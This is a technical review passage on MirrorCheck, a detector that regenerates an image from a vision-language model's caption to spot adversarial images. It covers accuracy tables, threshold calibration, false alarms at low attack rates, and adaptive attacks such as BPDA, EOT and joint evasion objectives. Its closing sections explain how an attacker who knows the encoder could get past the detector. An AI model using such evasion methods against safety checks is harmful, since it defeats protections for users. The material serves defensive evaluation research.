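$$q(z \mid x) = \text{Cat}(z; \pi(x)), \qquad p(x \mid z) = \text{Bernoulli}(x; \sigma(z))$$

In the first formula, the captioning model assigns a probability to each possible sentence $z$ given an image $x$. In the second, the generator makes some pictures more probable than others given a sentence. A Bernoulli distribution would treat each pixel as on or off, which is not how Stable Diffusion works, so this is more of an analogy than a derivation. Developers normally train the two halves of an autoencoder together to keep the reconstruction error low, but different teams trained MirrorCheck's captioning model and generator for different purposes.

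Reconstruction error alone doesn't seem to explain MirrorCheck's results. The first version of the paper compared MirrorCheck with MagNet and PuVAE, two detectors built on real autoencoders, which the researchers adapted from image classification. Across nine combinations of victim model and attack, accuracy was 51–85% for MagNet, 50–80% for PuVAE, and 63–98% for MirrorCheck with RN50. PuVAE beat MirrorCheck with RN50 in one case, by 78% to 73%.

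*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) reports similar evidence from a later detector, SAEgis. SAEgis inserts a sparse autoencoder into a vision-language model to rebuild the model's internal activations from a small number of active features. The researchers tested the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a sign of attack, but it was almost the same for clean and attacked images. The set of active features was much more informative.

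Unlike detectors that use an ordinary autoencoder, MirrorCheck reconstructs the image from the victim model's own caption. A targeted attack is designed to change that caption, and the change carries over into the reconstruction. An ordinary autoencoder doesn't depend on the caption, so it can reconstruct a slightly noisy dog photo as a dog photo even when the attack has changed the caption.

### Detection results

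The first version of the paper tested 100 clean images at a time, taken from the ImageNet validation set. The attack target for each image was a caption chosen at random from MS-COCO. These are the results for the transfer attack, with Stable Diffusion as the generator and RN50 as the encoder:

| Victim model | Average score, clean | Average score, attacked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.718 | 0.414 | 94% |
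| BLIP | 0.701 | 0.385 | 90% |
| BLIP-2 | 0.720 | 0.430 | 89% |
| Img2Prompt | 0.661 | 0.380 | 79% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.624 | 0.530 | 63% |

The current version uses 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images and three runs. Accuracy for the first four models was 91.6%, 90.5%, 88.2% and 84.1%, so the small tests gave reasonable estimates of accuracy.

All of these figures are for attackers who did not try to evade MirrorCheck. It did much worse against attackers who also optimized against its image encoders. Using random captions as targets also makes detection easier, because a random caption usually describes a completely different scene, whereas some attacks alter only one object.

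MirrorCheck clearly fails on MiniGPT-4, where even its stochastic version, described below, reached only 67%, while CIDER and JailGuard both reached 85%. The table suggests two causes. First, clean images scored lower than with any other victim, so MiniGPT-4's descriptions were apparently poor prompts for the generator. They may have been too long, since the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 reads only the first 77 tokens. Second, attacked images scored higher than with the other victims, perhaps because the attack often left part of the description true, giving MirrorCheck less of a mismatch to detect.

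Other generators gave somewhat better results. Fares and colleagues tried UniDiffuser, which can produce both images and captions, and ControlNet, an extension of Stable Diffusion that can follow a guiding picture, such as an outline, along with the text. The accuracies below are for the same attack and encoder, and those for UniDiffuser and ControlNet also appear to come from the 100-image tests.

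| Victim model | Stable Diffusion | UniDiffuser | ControlNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 94% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| BLIP | 90% | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 89% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Img2Prompt | 79% | 88.5% | 96.5% |

The last figure in the table needs checking because the clean scores for Img2Prompt with ControlNet match those with Stable Diffusion to three decimal places for all five encoders. Two different generators would not produce such a match by chance, so one of the rows is probably a copying error.

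### When the attacker used the same encoder

One of the 1,000-image results looks odd. With UniDiffuser as the victim and ViT-B/32 as the encoder, images from the transfer attack scored higher on average (0.807) than clean images (0.750). MirrorCheck flagged 36.8% of the attacked images and 63.6% of the clean ones, so its detection accuracy was 36.6%, worse than guessing.

According to the first version of the paper, which has nearly the same scores, this happened because the attacker had used the same encoder to build the images.

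This is the same weakness that probably undermines the plain CLIP check. The transfer attack pulls the photo's embedding towards that of a drawing of the false caption, made with a generator such as Stable Diffusion. In formula form, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; d\big(\tilde I(x + \delta),\; \tilde I(G(t^*; \eta))\big)$$

where $t^*$ is the false caption, $\tilde I$ is the surrogate encoder and $d$ is the distance between embeddings. If the attack works, the victim model outputs something close to $t^*$. MirrorCheck then draws that caption and compares the drawing with the attacked photo. When $\tilde I$ and $I$ are the same encoder, this is almost exactly the similarity that the attacker has just maximized, without knowing that MirrorCheck exists.

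The other four CLIP encoders detected the same attacked images with 87–92% accuracy, and averaging the scores of all five gave 87%. The architecture doesn't seem to be the problem. With UniDiffuser as the generator, OpenCLIP's version of ViT-B/32, which has the same design but different training data, reached 90% accuracy, compared with 47% for the original CLIP encoder. The OpenCLIP scores averaged 0.659 for clean images and 0.371 for attacked ones.

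ControlNet also helped. Even with the original ViT-B/32, attacked images scored only 0.554, and accuracy was 89.5%. This would make sense if the researchers gave ControlNet an outline taken from the input photo, because the new image would then combine the false caption with the layout of the real scene and no longer look like the image the attacker had aimed for.

The blind spot also disappeared with the query attack, which starts from the transfer attack's images and adjusts them by repeatedly querying the victim model. In the first version's tests, these images scored an average of only 0.517 with ViT-B/32. The query stage optimizes the victim model's text output and apparently moves the image's embedding away from the drawing's.

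Averaging several encoders solves the problem only while most of them are unaffected. Recent transfer attacks optimize against many encoders at once, and the one that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used on commercial models optimized against eight. If several of those were also in MirrorCheck's average, the attacked images could score well overall. Attack-Bard, one of the attacks Fares and colleagues describe, uses several encoders but only pushes the image's embedding away from the original. An attack that used several encoders to pull the embedding towards a picture of the false caption would be a harder test.

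### Choosing the generator and encoders at random

The stochastic version of MirrorCheck tries to make the defender's choices unpredictable. It picks a generator at random, picks one or more image encoders at random, and adds fresh random noise to the encoders' weights. Fares and colleagues call an encoder altered in this way a one-time-use encoder. If $G_k$ is the chosen generator and $\phi_i$ are the weights of encoder $i$, the score is

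$$s(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(I_{\phi_i + \gamma_i}(x),\; I_{\phi_i + \gamma_i}(G_k(t; \eta))\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of encoders and $\gamma_i$ is the noise. The idea is that an attacker who knows the list of possible models still doesn't know which exact function the defender will compute.

The noise has to be large enough to change the encoder and small enough to leave it useful. The researchers tested this by adding noise of different sizes to all the weights of ViT-B/32. These are the average scores for two victim models under the transfer attack:

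| Size of noise | BLIP, clean | BLIP, attacked | UniDiffuser, clean | UniDiffuser, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 0.728 | 0.478 | 0.751 | 0.804 |
| 0.001 | 0.741 | 0.506 | 0.755 | 0.778 |
| 0.01 | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.867 | 0.872 |
| 0.1 | 0.715 | 0.706 | 0.721 | 0.717 |

Fares and colleagues recommend altering the encoder with noise between 0.0001 and 0.01. At 0.01, the encoder gives clean and attacked images almost the same score, so it is useless for detecting attacks. At 0.001, the attacked UniDiffuser images still score higher than the clean ones, and at 0.005 they score only slightly lower (0.789 against 0.799). At these two lower levels, the altered encoder is apparently still similar enough to the original for an attack built on the original to work on it.

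They also tried adding noise to single layers. In the encoder's final normalization layer, noise as large as 0.5 did little harm, which they take to mean that a defender can produce many different usable encoders. But attacked UniDiffuser images still scored higher than clean ones, at 0.781 against 0.723. Clean images scored clearly higher only with noise of 0.1 in a normalization layer near the input, at 0.785 against 0.698. The same setting narrowed BLIP's gap from 0.25 to 0.19. Against an attacker who happened to use the defender's encoder, switching to a differently trained one works much better than adding noise.

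The reported accuracy of the stochastic version is probably too high. In ten of the twelve combinations of victim and attack, it equals the best accuracy among the fifteen fixed settings that Fares and colleagues tested, but a random choice should sometimes land on a worse setting. For example, when UniDiffuser was both the victim and the generator, accuracy under the transfer attack ranged from 47% to 93.5% across the five CLIP encoders. Picking an encoder at random for each image would give an expected accuracy of 82.7%. Combining several encoders might do better, but there is no obvious reason it would so often match the best fixed setting exactly.

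The paper also reports that 82.7% as the result for an "ensemble" of the five encoders. In the tables for UniDiffuser and ControlNet as generators, the ensemble figures are averages of the five encoders' accuracies. They don't measure the accuracy of a detector that averages the five similarity scores before deciding, as the ensemble in the main tests does.

### Using MirrorCheck with a classifier

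MirrorCheck can also protect an ordinary image classifier. The defender gives the generator the predicted class name instead of a caption, then compares the two images as before. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, the best setting reached 92.5% against a simple one-step attack (FGSM) and 87% against its repeated version (BIM). On ImageNet, with another classifier, the best figures were 76.5% and 80%, respectively.

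Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 59% and 73.5% against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, two attacks designed to find the smallest change that alters the label. Clean and attacked images had similar scores. With ViT-B/16, for instance, clean images averaged 0.695 and Carlini-Wagner images averaged 0.620.

This is difficult partly because a class name gives very little information about a picture. "Dog" doesn't specify the breed, pose or background, so even the correct label may lead to a poor match. The attacks were also untargeted, and such attacks often move an image to a similar class because that takes the smallest change. If a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the generator draws another furry animal. The captioning tests avoided this problem by using random target captions.

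Fares and colleagues compare these figures with those for Feature Squeezing, an older detector that checks whether a prediction changes when detail is removed from the image. Feature Squeezing scored between 12.5% and 64.4%. On an equal mix of clean and attacked images, a detector that flagged nothing would be 50% accurate, so the lower figures are probably the share of attacked images caught rather than overall accuracy. If so, the comparison exaggerates MirrorCheck's advantage.

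### Running time

MirrorCheck takes about 15 seconds per image. Fares and colleagues report that using fewer generation steps reduces this to 1.2 seconds (their standard setting was 50 steps for a 512-by-512-pixel image). But comparing the embeddings takes about 10 of the 15 seconds, and fewer generation steps can't shorten that part, so the faster setup must have changed something else as well, perhaps the number of encoders.

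Ten seconds is surprisingly long for this step, since Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector embeds an image and several altered copies with a CLIP-style model in about 30 milliseconds. Some of the 10 seconds may be overhead, such as loading encoders into memory, which a production system would do once. A total of one or two seconds therefore seems achievable on suitable hardware, though the defender still has to keep an image generator running.

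The main disadvantage is that MirrorCheck does all of this work for every image, and most uploaded images are clean. VALD runs its slow steps only on suspicious images, and Kadvil and colleagues suggest that other defenses could use VALD's quick detection stage. If MirrorCheck ran only on images that fail VALD's first test, which include about 5% of clean images, its 15 seconds would add an average of about 0.75 seconds per clean image. However, the combined detector would miss any attack that passed the first test, and there seems to be no published test of this combination.

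### Mistakes by the captioning model and the generator

A low similarity score means the original and regenerated images differ, but an attack is only one possible reason. MirrorCheck can flag a clean image because the caption was wrong or left too much out, or because the generator rendered the caption badly.

Vague captions are probably a common cause. "A man standing in a room" may be true of a photo taken in a hospital ward, but the generator will probably draw a living room. The results for the five victim models fit this explanation, since the two with the lowest clean scores, Img2Prompt and MiniGPT-4, also had the lowest accuracy. Fares and colleagues used both to answer questions about images. An answer such as "yes" or "blue" gives a generator almost nothing to draw, so a defender protecting this kind of system has to ask for a separate description, which takes more time and can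 miss an attack aimed at one particular question.

Cluttered scenes cause a similar problem. A caption for a photo of a street market might mention the stalls and the crowd but not the signs, bicycles and buildings behind them. The generator then fills in the background itself. ImageNet photographs usually show one main object and are fairly easy to describe in a sentence, so false alarms could be more frequent on the photographs people send to a chat assistant.

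Some images would be hard for the generator even with a perfect caption. Stable Diffusion 1.4 rarely produces readable text, so its version of a screenshot, receipt or street sign will usually contain meaningless shapes. It also can't reproduce a private person's face from a description. How much this lowers the score depends on how sensitive the encoder is to identity. If it mostly responds to "portrait of a woman", a picture of any woman may score highly. Some generators also return a blank image when their safety filter flags the result, which would make a harmless medical photograph look like an attack.

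Both kinds of false alarm may be less common with current models, because newer generators draw text and complex scenes much better and newer captioning models give more detail. A generator still can't restore anything the caption omitted. Much longer captions would help, provided the generator can follow them.

The score also drops when the model misreads an unusual but clean photo, and MirrorCheck can't distinguish this error from an attack. This is acceptable in some systems, because a warning that the description may be wrong is useful whatever the cause. It is a bigger problem if the system blocks or reports users for uploading adversarial images.

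The generator can also hide a real attack. If the false caption changes only a number, a colour or the position of an object, the generator may fail to render that detail, and the encoder may also fail to detect it. The regenerated picture then matches the original closely enough for the attack to go undetected.

### Tests by other researchers

No independent replication of MirrorCheck seems to have been published. Later detection papers cite it but leave it out of their main comparisons. Kadvil and colleagues compare VALD with SmoothVLM and an adversarially trained model, and the SAEgis experiments use two other detectors as baselines. The models in MirrorCheck's own tests all date from 2024 or earlier.

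*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* criticizes earlier detectors, including MirrorCheck, for not being tested against the latest attacks and for using fixed datasets. The paper's own detector, SAEgis, looks for features that are more active in attacked images than in clean ones, and sets its threshold on clean images so that about 2% of them are flagged. One of the baselines compares a model's internal activations with the averages for clean and attacked images. Its precision (the share of flagged images that were really attacked) was nearly perfect on the kind of images it had learned from, but fell to about 70% on average when it was moved between everyday photos and medical images, or between two collections of everyday photos. SAEgis kept both its precision and the share of attacks it caught above 90% in most of these tests, but the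 paper didn't test it against an attacker who knows about the detector.

MirrorCheck doesn't learn from examples of attacks, so it should have less trouble than these detectors when the attack changes. It could have much more trouble when the type of image changes. A general image generator is unlikely to turn "a chest X-ray with a small shadow in the left lung" into a close match for a particular patient's scan, and a threshold chosen on ImageNet photographs might flag a large share of clean scans.

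## Setting the detection threshold and counting false alarms

MirrorCheck flags an image when its similarity score is below a threshold that the defender chooses. Raising the threshold catches more attacked images but also flags more clean ones. A ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

### Choosing a point on the ROC curve

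Fares and colleagues recommend the threshold that maximizes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Medical researchers call this difference Youden's J. For MirrorCheck with BLIP, RN50 and the transfer attack, the two rates were 90.5% and 9.6%, so J was 80.9 percentage points.

The published rates don't seem to come from this rule. When the attacker and the detector used the same encoder, MirrorCheck flagged a smaller share of attacked images than of clean ones, which makes J negative, even though a detector that flags nothing has a J of zero. In nearly every row of the results, the share of attacks missed is within half a point of the share of clean images flagged, which suggests that the researchers used the threshold at which the two error rates are equal.

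A defender can't compute J without examples of attacked images, and a threshold tuned to one attack may be wrong for the next. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) warn that calibrating a threshold on the test data inflates the results, and that a point picked from a test set's ROC curve can be hard to reproduce on real traffic.

The rule also contains a hidden judgement about costs. People often describe it as treating a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, but Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this is true only when half of the cases are positive. Suppose a share $p$ of images are attacked, each missed attack costs $c_{\text{miss}}$ and each false alarm costs $c_{\text{false}}$. The average cost per image is

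$$p\,(1-\text{TPR})\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}\,c_{\text{false}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The threshold that minimizes this cost is the one that maximizes

$$\text{TPR} - \frac{(1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}}{p\,c_{\text{miss}}}\,\text{FPR}$$

Youden's J gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight. If a fraction $p$ of images is attacked, this implies that one miss is $(1-p)/p$ times as bad as one false alarm. That is 99 times as bad if one image in 100 is attacked, and 999 times as bad if one in 1,000 is.

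Few defenders would deliberately choose a fraction of 999. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms and one image in 1,000 is attacked, the fraction is about 50, so raising the false positive rate by one percentage point is worthwhile only if it raises the true positive rate by at least 50 points. With the same weighting, MirrorCheck at its published rates is worse than no detector. Over a million images, a defender with no detector would miss all 1,000 attacks, which is as bad as 20,000 false alarms. MirrorCheck would miss 95 attacks and raise roughly 95,900 false alarms, which together are as bad as 97,800 false alarms.

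### False alarms when attacks are rare

This table applies MirrorCheck's rates of 90.5% and 9.6% to a million images:

| Share of images attacked | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 452,500 | 48,000 | 90.4% | 90.45% |
| One in 100 | 9,050 | 95,040 | 8.7% | 90.40% |
| One in 1,000 | 905 | 95,904 | 0.9% | 90.40% |

The detector is equally good in every row, and its accuracy hardly changes, but when one image in 1,000 is attacked, more than 99% of its flags are false alarms. A test set that is half attacked images doesn't show this, because it has far fewer clean images per attack than real traffic probably would. The calculation also assumes that attackers ignore MirrorCheck, and attackers who know about it would lower the share of correct flags further.

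Fares and colleagues report that MirrorCheck's performance improved overall as the share of clean images rose from 50% to 99.9%, and conclude that it is reliable even when attacks are rare. However, they measured performance by accuracy and ROC AUC, when the relevant measure is precision, the share of flags that are correct. AUC depends only on the true and false positive rates, which testers measure separately on attacked and clean images, so adding clean images changes it only by chance. Accuracy can be high even for a useless detector, since one that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate when 99.9% of images are clean.

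Arp and colleagues illustrate the same problem with artificial data containing one positive case for every 100 negatives. The ROC curve looks excellent, but the precision is too low for many security uses.

Unusually, Kadvil and colleagues measured precision at two proportions of clean to attacked images. Against one attack, VALD's precision fell from 96% when half of the images were clean to about 57% when 95% were clean, although its accuracy hardly changed. If one image in 1,000 were attacked and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would be under 3%.

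Security researchers have long known about this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, so the false positive rate matters much more. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that it is still unclear what counts as a low false alarm rate.

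For half of MirrorCheck's flags to be correct when one image in 1,000 is attacked, its false positive rate would need to be about 0.09%, around a hundredth of the published rate. This assumes that it still catches 90.5% of attacks.

### Setting the threshold on clean images alone

A defender can instead choose an acceptable false alarm rate and set the threshold using only clean images, which requires no guess about the next attack. To allow 5% false alarms with MirrorCheck, the defender would score 1,000 clean images, sort the scores and put the threshold just above the 50th lowest. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes a detector calibrated this way, also at 5%, because most real inputs are benign and a detector with many false alarms would be useless for many security tasks. VALD and SAEgis also set their thresholds this way.

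The clean images used to set the threshold should include the unusual but harmless inputs that the system will meet. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, adds patches of random noise to clean images and sets the threshold so that fewer than 5% of them are flagged. With that threshold, the detector caught an average of 97.8% of attacked inputs for one robot model and 93.8% for another, and flagged 1.7% and 0.9% of ordinary clean inputs. For a detector that checks captions, the equivalent images would be screenshots, cluttered scenes and heavily compressed photos.

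A detector calibrated to a 5% false positive rate may have a different rate in use. *PASA* (2024), which presents another detector, notes that the rate on new images is very unlikely to match the rate on the calibration images. The defender therefore has to measure it again on clean images that weren't used for calibration.

Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, use a stricter rule that leaves a margin for bad luck in the calibration sample. Let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable false positive rate and $\delta$ the acceptable risk of exceeding it. With $n$ clean calibration images, the defender may let the threshold flag at most $m$ of them, where $m$ is the largest number that satisfies

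$$\sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{n}{i}\,\alpha^i\,(1-\alpha)^{n-i} \le \delta$$

The left side is the chance that a detector with a false positive rate of exactly $\alpha$ would flag $m$ or fewer of the $n$ images. Wan and Yang set $\alpha$ to 0.1% and $\delta$ to 5%, and calibrate on 50,000 images. A simple 0.1% cut-off would flag 50 of those images, but this rule allows only about 38.

Even $m = 0$ fails when $n$ is too small, so the formula also gives the minimum size of the calibration set. At 95% confidence, a 5% target needs at least 59 clean images, a 1% target needs 299, and a 0.1% target needs 2,995. The 1,000 clean images in MirrorCheck's tests would be too few to guarantee the 0.1% target. The guarantee holds only if the calibration images are an independent random sample of the clean images the system will receive.

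Lowering the false positive rate usually means catching fewer attacks, sometimes far fewer. Wan and Yang set several detectors to the same target false positive rate of 0.1% and tested them on images that had fooled CLIP at a perturbation limit of 3/255. Feature Squeezing caught only 21% of PGD attacks. TTP, which compares the image with padded copies, caught 96% of PGD attacks but only 59% of those from an APGD variant. VoteAlign, which looks for signs of attack in CLIP's internal features, caught over 99% of both, with 27 false alarms in 100,000 clean images. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, about 79% of the images VoteAlign flagged would be real attacks. However, VoteAlign learned from PGD examples, and none of the attacks tried to evade the detectors.

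There seems to be no published detection rate for MirrorCheck at such a low false positive rate. With BLIP and RN50, the lowest score for a clean image was 0.162, while attacked images averaged 0.395. Unless that clean image was an extreme outlier, a threshold low enough to avoid nearly all false alarms would probably miss most attacks.

### What happens to a flagged image

How many false alarms a system can tolerate depends on what it does with a flagged image. Refusing to answer is the simplest response and one of the worst for users. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, MirrorCheck would refuse about 106 clean images for every attacked image it stopped.

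**Human review** avoids those refusals but takes a lot of work. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each flagged image, finding the 905 attacks in a million images would take about 800 hours. Each check is fairly easy, since a person can usually see whether a caption matches a photo even without noticing the perturbation, but it is hard to stay attentive when almost every alarm is false. Axelsson thinks security staff would soon learn to ignore such a system, even if they had time to investigate every alarm. He mentions that people in the security business have long advised defeating a burglar alarm during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms.

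A false alarm does much less harm when the system repairs flagged images, provided the repair leaves clean images intact. With VALD, for instance, a false alarm mainly adds processing time. A 5% false positive rate may then be acceptable, though it would be far too high for a system that bans users after a flag.

Another option is to give flagged images a slower second check. Smits similarly argues that Youden's J can be a sensible rule for screening for a rare disease if a positive result only sends the patient to a doctor.

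### Combining a cheap check with a costly one

If the first check costs $c_1$ per image and sends a share $f$ of images to a second check that costs $c_2$, the average cost is

$$c_1 + f\,c_2, \qquad f = p\,\text{TPR}_1 + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}_1$$

When attacks are rare, $f$ is close to the first check's false positive rate, so the second check runs almost entirely on clean images.

Suppose the first check takes 0.1 seconds, catches 99% of attacks and flags 5% of clean images, which is roughly how VALD performs. MirrorCheck then spends 15 seconds on each flagged image, and the system raises an alarm only if both checks flag it. For a million images with 1,000 attacks, the results would be:

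| Setup | Average time per image | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck on every image | 15 s | 905 | 95,904 | 0.9% |
| Both checks, with independent errors | 0.9 s | 896 | 4,795 | 16% |
| Both checks, with errors that overlap as much as possible | 0.9 s | 905 | 49,950 | 1.8% |

If the two checks' errors are independent, the defender can multiply their false positive rates to get a combined rate of 0.48%. If every clean image that fails the first check also fails the second, the combined rate stays at 5%, about ten times as high. The time saved is the same in both cases.

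Two checks are likely to share some false alarms, because an unusual image may confuse both. The overlap was large in VoteAlign, which raises an alarm only when two separately trained scoring rules agree. Both rules read the same CLIP features. From the figures that Wan and Yang report, one rule alone raised about 77 false alarms per 100,000 clean images and the other about 48. If their errors were independent, both rules would almost never flag the same clean image, but they did so for about 29 images per 100,000. Adding the second rule still removed 62% of the first rule's false alarms, and it raised the average number of missed attacks only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066.

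A defender should therefore pair checks that use different evidence. VALD's first stage tests whether an image's embedding is stable under small changes, while MirrorCheck tests whether the caption describes the image, so their errors may overlap less than VoteAlign's. The first check should also flag images readily, so few attacks get past it.

### When to recalibrate

A threshold is valid only for the setup used to choose it. MirrorCheck's scores shift with the captioning model, the image generator and the encoder, and Fares and colleagues advise recalibrating whenever the generator or encoder changes.

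A change in the type of image can have an even larger effect. Wan and Yang took detectors calibrated on ImageNet and tested them on satellite images. One detector, GeoLID, flagged 57% of the clean satellite images. Recalibrating on satellite images reduced this to 0.2%, but also reduced the share of attacks GeoLID caught from 84% to 29%. Recalibration can't separate clean and attacked images whose scores overlap.

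Defenders can notice some of these changes without knowing which images are attacked. When attacks are rare, the share of all images flagged is almost the same as the false positive rate, so a sudden rise means either the images have changed or an attack is under way. Recalibrating the threshold automatically on live traffic would be risky. If one image in 1,000 is attacked and the defender sets the threshold to flag the most suspicious 0.1%, the attacked images could largely determine where the threshold falls. An attacker could also upload many suspicious-looking images to make the detector more lenient. Recalibrating on a separate set of images known to be clean, updated as users' uploads change, is safer.

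## Testing a detector against attacks that also optimize for consistency

A threshold chosen on clean images keeps false alarms at a known level, but it doesn't determine how many attacks the detector will miss. An attacker who knows how the detector works can optimize an image to produce both a false caption and a good consistency score. The defender has to try this attack to find out how often it succeeds, and researchers have often not tried very hard to break their own defenses.

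### How earlier defenses failed

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the model.

At every step, PGD uses a gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel value would affect the attack's success. If a defense makes the gradient useless, PGD can fail to find an adversarial image even when many exist within the budget. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients, and seven of the nine defenses relied on it.

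Attacks that worked around obfuscated gradients completely defeated six of the seven defenses that relied on them and partly defeated the other. Four of the defended classifiers fell to 0% accuracy. One of the seven defenses was a method for detecting adversarial images, and accuracy with it fell to 5%. Adversarial training, which doesn't seem to rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

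Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defenses, almost all of which had already been tested this way, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of a baseline model.

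Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defenses. Researchers had commonly tested their own defenses with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. Tramèr and colleagues used consistently simpler attacks than the original papers had, keeping them as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a better-chosen objective. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses, and they conclude that a tester has to design a new attack for each defense.

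### Finding a usable gradient

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of bad gradients, and MirrorCheck has all three. Its caption consists of separate words, and a tiny change to a pixel either leaves a word alone or swaps it for another, so the caption provides no useful gradient. The generator starts from random noise, and MirrorCheck's stochastic version also picks its models at random, so the gradient differs on every run. The generator also applies its denoising network 50 times in a row, which can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Fares and colleagues noted in an earlier version of their paper that MirrorCheck shatters the gradients. Shattered gradients make a naive attack fail, but they don't make the underlying check harder to fool.

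Backward-pass approximation, or BPDA, deals with steps that have no useful gradient. The tester runs the real defense on the image, but computes the gradient as if the awkward step were a similar, smooth one. Suppose a defense $g$ compresses the image slightly before passing it to a classifier $f$. Compression barely changes the picture, so for the gradient the tester can pretend that $g$ does nothing:

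$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but usually good enough over many steps. The substitute has to stay out of the forward calculation. When Athalye and colleagues used it there too, the attack became far weaker or failed, because it was then targeting a different system. If BPDA breaks a defense that ordinary PGD could not, the defense seemed strong only because the gradient was missing.

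A captioning step is harder to replace with a differentiable approximation than compression is, because compression outputs a slightly altered image while captioning outputs a sentence. The earlier version of the MirrorCheck paper uses an adapter, a small network that passes the victim model's internal text embedding to the image generator without writing out a caption. The attack can then compute gradients through the whole chain. But if the adapter translates the embedding badly, the attack optimizes for an image that the real generator wouldn't produce, and the test makes the detector look stronger than it is.

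Averaging over randomness, known as expectation over transformation or EOT, deals with random defenses. At every step, the tester runs the defense several times with different random draws $r_i$ and averages the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L_r(x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L_{r_i}(x)$$

Here $L_r$ is the quantity the attack optimizes. The attacker needs to know only the range of possible draws, not which one the defender will make, and the resulting image works on most of them. If the attack gets much stronger as $n$ grows, the randomness was hiding the gradient. Using only one draw per step is therefore not an adequate test of a random defense.

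Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes square blocks of pixels at random positions and keeps a change only if the attack's score improves. It is one of the attacks in AutoAttack, the set that Villani and colleagues used on Multi-Shield. Researchers use it mainly as a cross-check. An attacker with gradients has strictly more information than one without, so if Square Attack finds adversarial images where PGD finds none, something is wrong with the PGD test. Tramèr and colleagues also found that gradient-free attacks sometimes did better on objectives that are hard to differentiate.

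If Square Attack fails against a slow detector, that is fairly weak evidence that the detector is robust, because the attack has to run the whole defense for every change it tries. MirrorCheck takes 15 seconds per image, so 5,000 attempts on a single picture would take about 21 hours, and a tester will be tempted to stop after a few hundred.

### The two-part objective

To evade MirrorCheck, an attack has to fool the captioning model and also keep the attacked image similar to the picture that the generator draws from the false caption. Fares and colleagues write this as a sum of two distances. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for

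$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; d\big(\tilde I(x+\delta),\, \tilde I(G(t^*;\eta))\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} d\big(I_j(x+\delta),\, I_j(x_{\text{gen}})\big)$$

The first distance is the transfer attack's objective from earlier, with the target caption $t^*$ and the surrogate encoder $\tilde I$. The second imitates the detector by comparing the attacked image with $x_{\text{gen}}$, the picture generated from the victim model's current caption for that image, and averaging the result over $N$ encoders $I_j$.

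This version gives the two parts equal weight, and there is no reason to think that equal weights make the strongest attack. *VLMShield* (2026) presents a detector for malicious prompts and tests it with a similar joint objective, apparently with a weight $\lambda$ on evasion. At $\lambda = 1$, image-based attacks got past the detector 5.0% of the time, but only 13.2% of the outputs were harmful, giving a combined success rate of 0.66%. At $\lambda = 0.5$, fewer attacks got past (3.2%), but 42.6% of the outputs were harmful, and the combined rate was 1.37%, about twice what a test at $\lambda = 1$ alone would have found.

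These combined rates come from multiplying two percentages, which is correct only if the second percentage is calculated from the attacks that got past the detector. Directly counting the images that meet both conditions is safer.

### Whether the two goals conflict

Fares and colleagues argue that these requirements conflict. A false caption leads to a regenerated picture unlike the photo, and making the caption more accurate to avoid this weakens the attack.

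This argument is weaker than it would be if a person compared the two pictures. A person would see a dog in one and tools in the other, whatever the perturbation, but MirrorCheck compares them with image encoders, which attackers can fool. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* presents a recent attack that only aligns encoder embeddings, yet makes a vision-language model describe a military tank as an ambulance. An encoder fooled in this way would give similar embeddings to the photo of the tank and a drawing of an ambulance.

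When the attacker knows the encoder, the two goals are almost the same. Both require the attacked photo to have the embedding of an image of what the false caption describes, and the attacker can make that image in advance. The attacker doesn't need a gradient through the captioning model or the generator, so none of the obfuscation described above matters.

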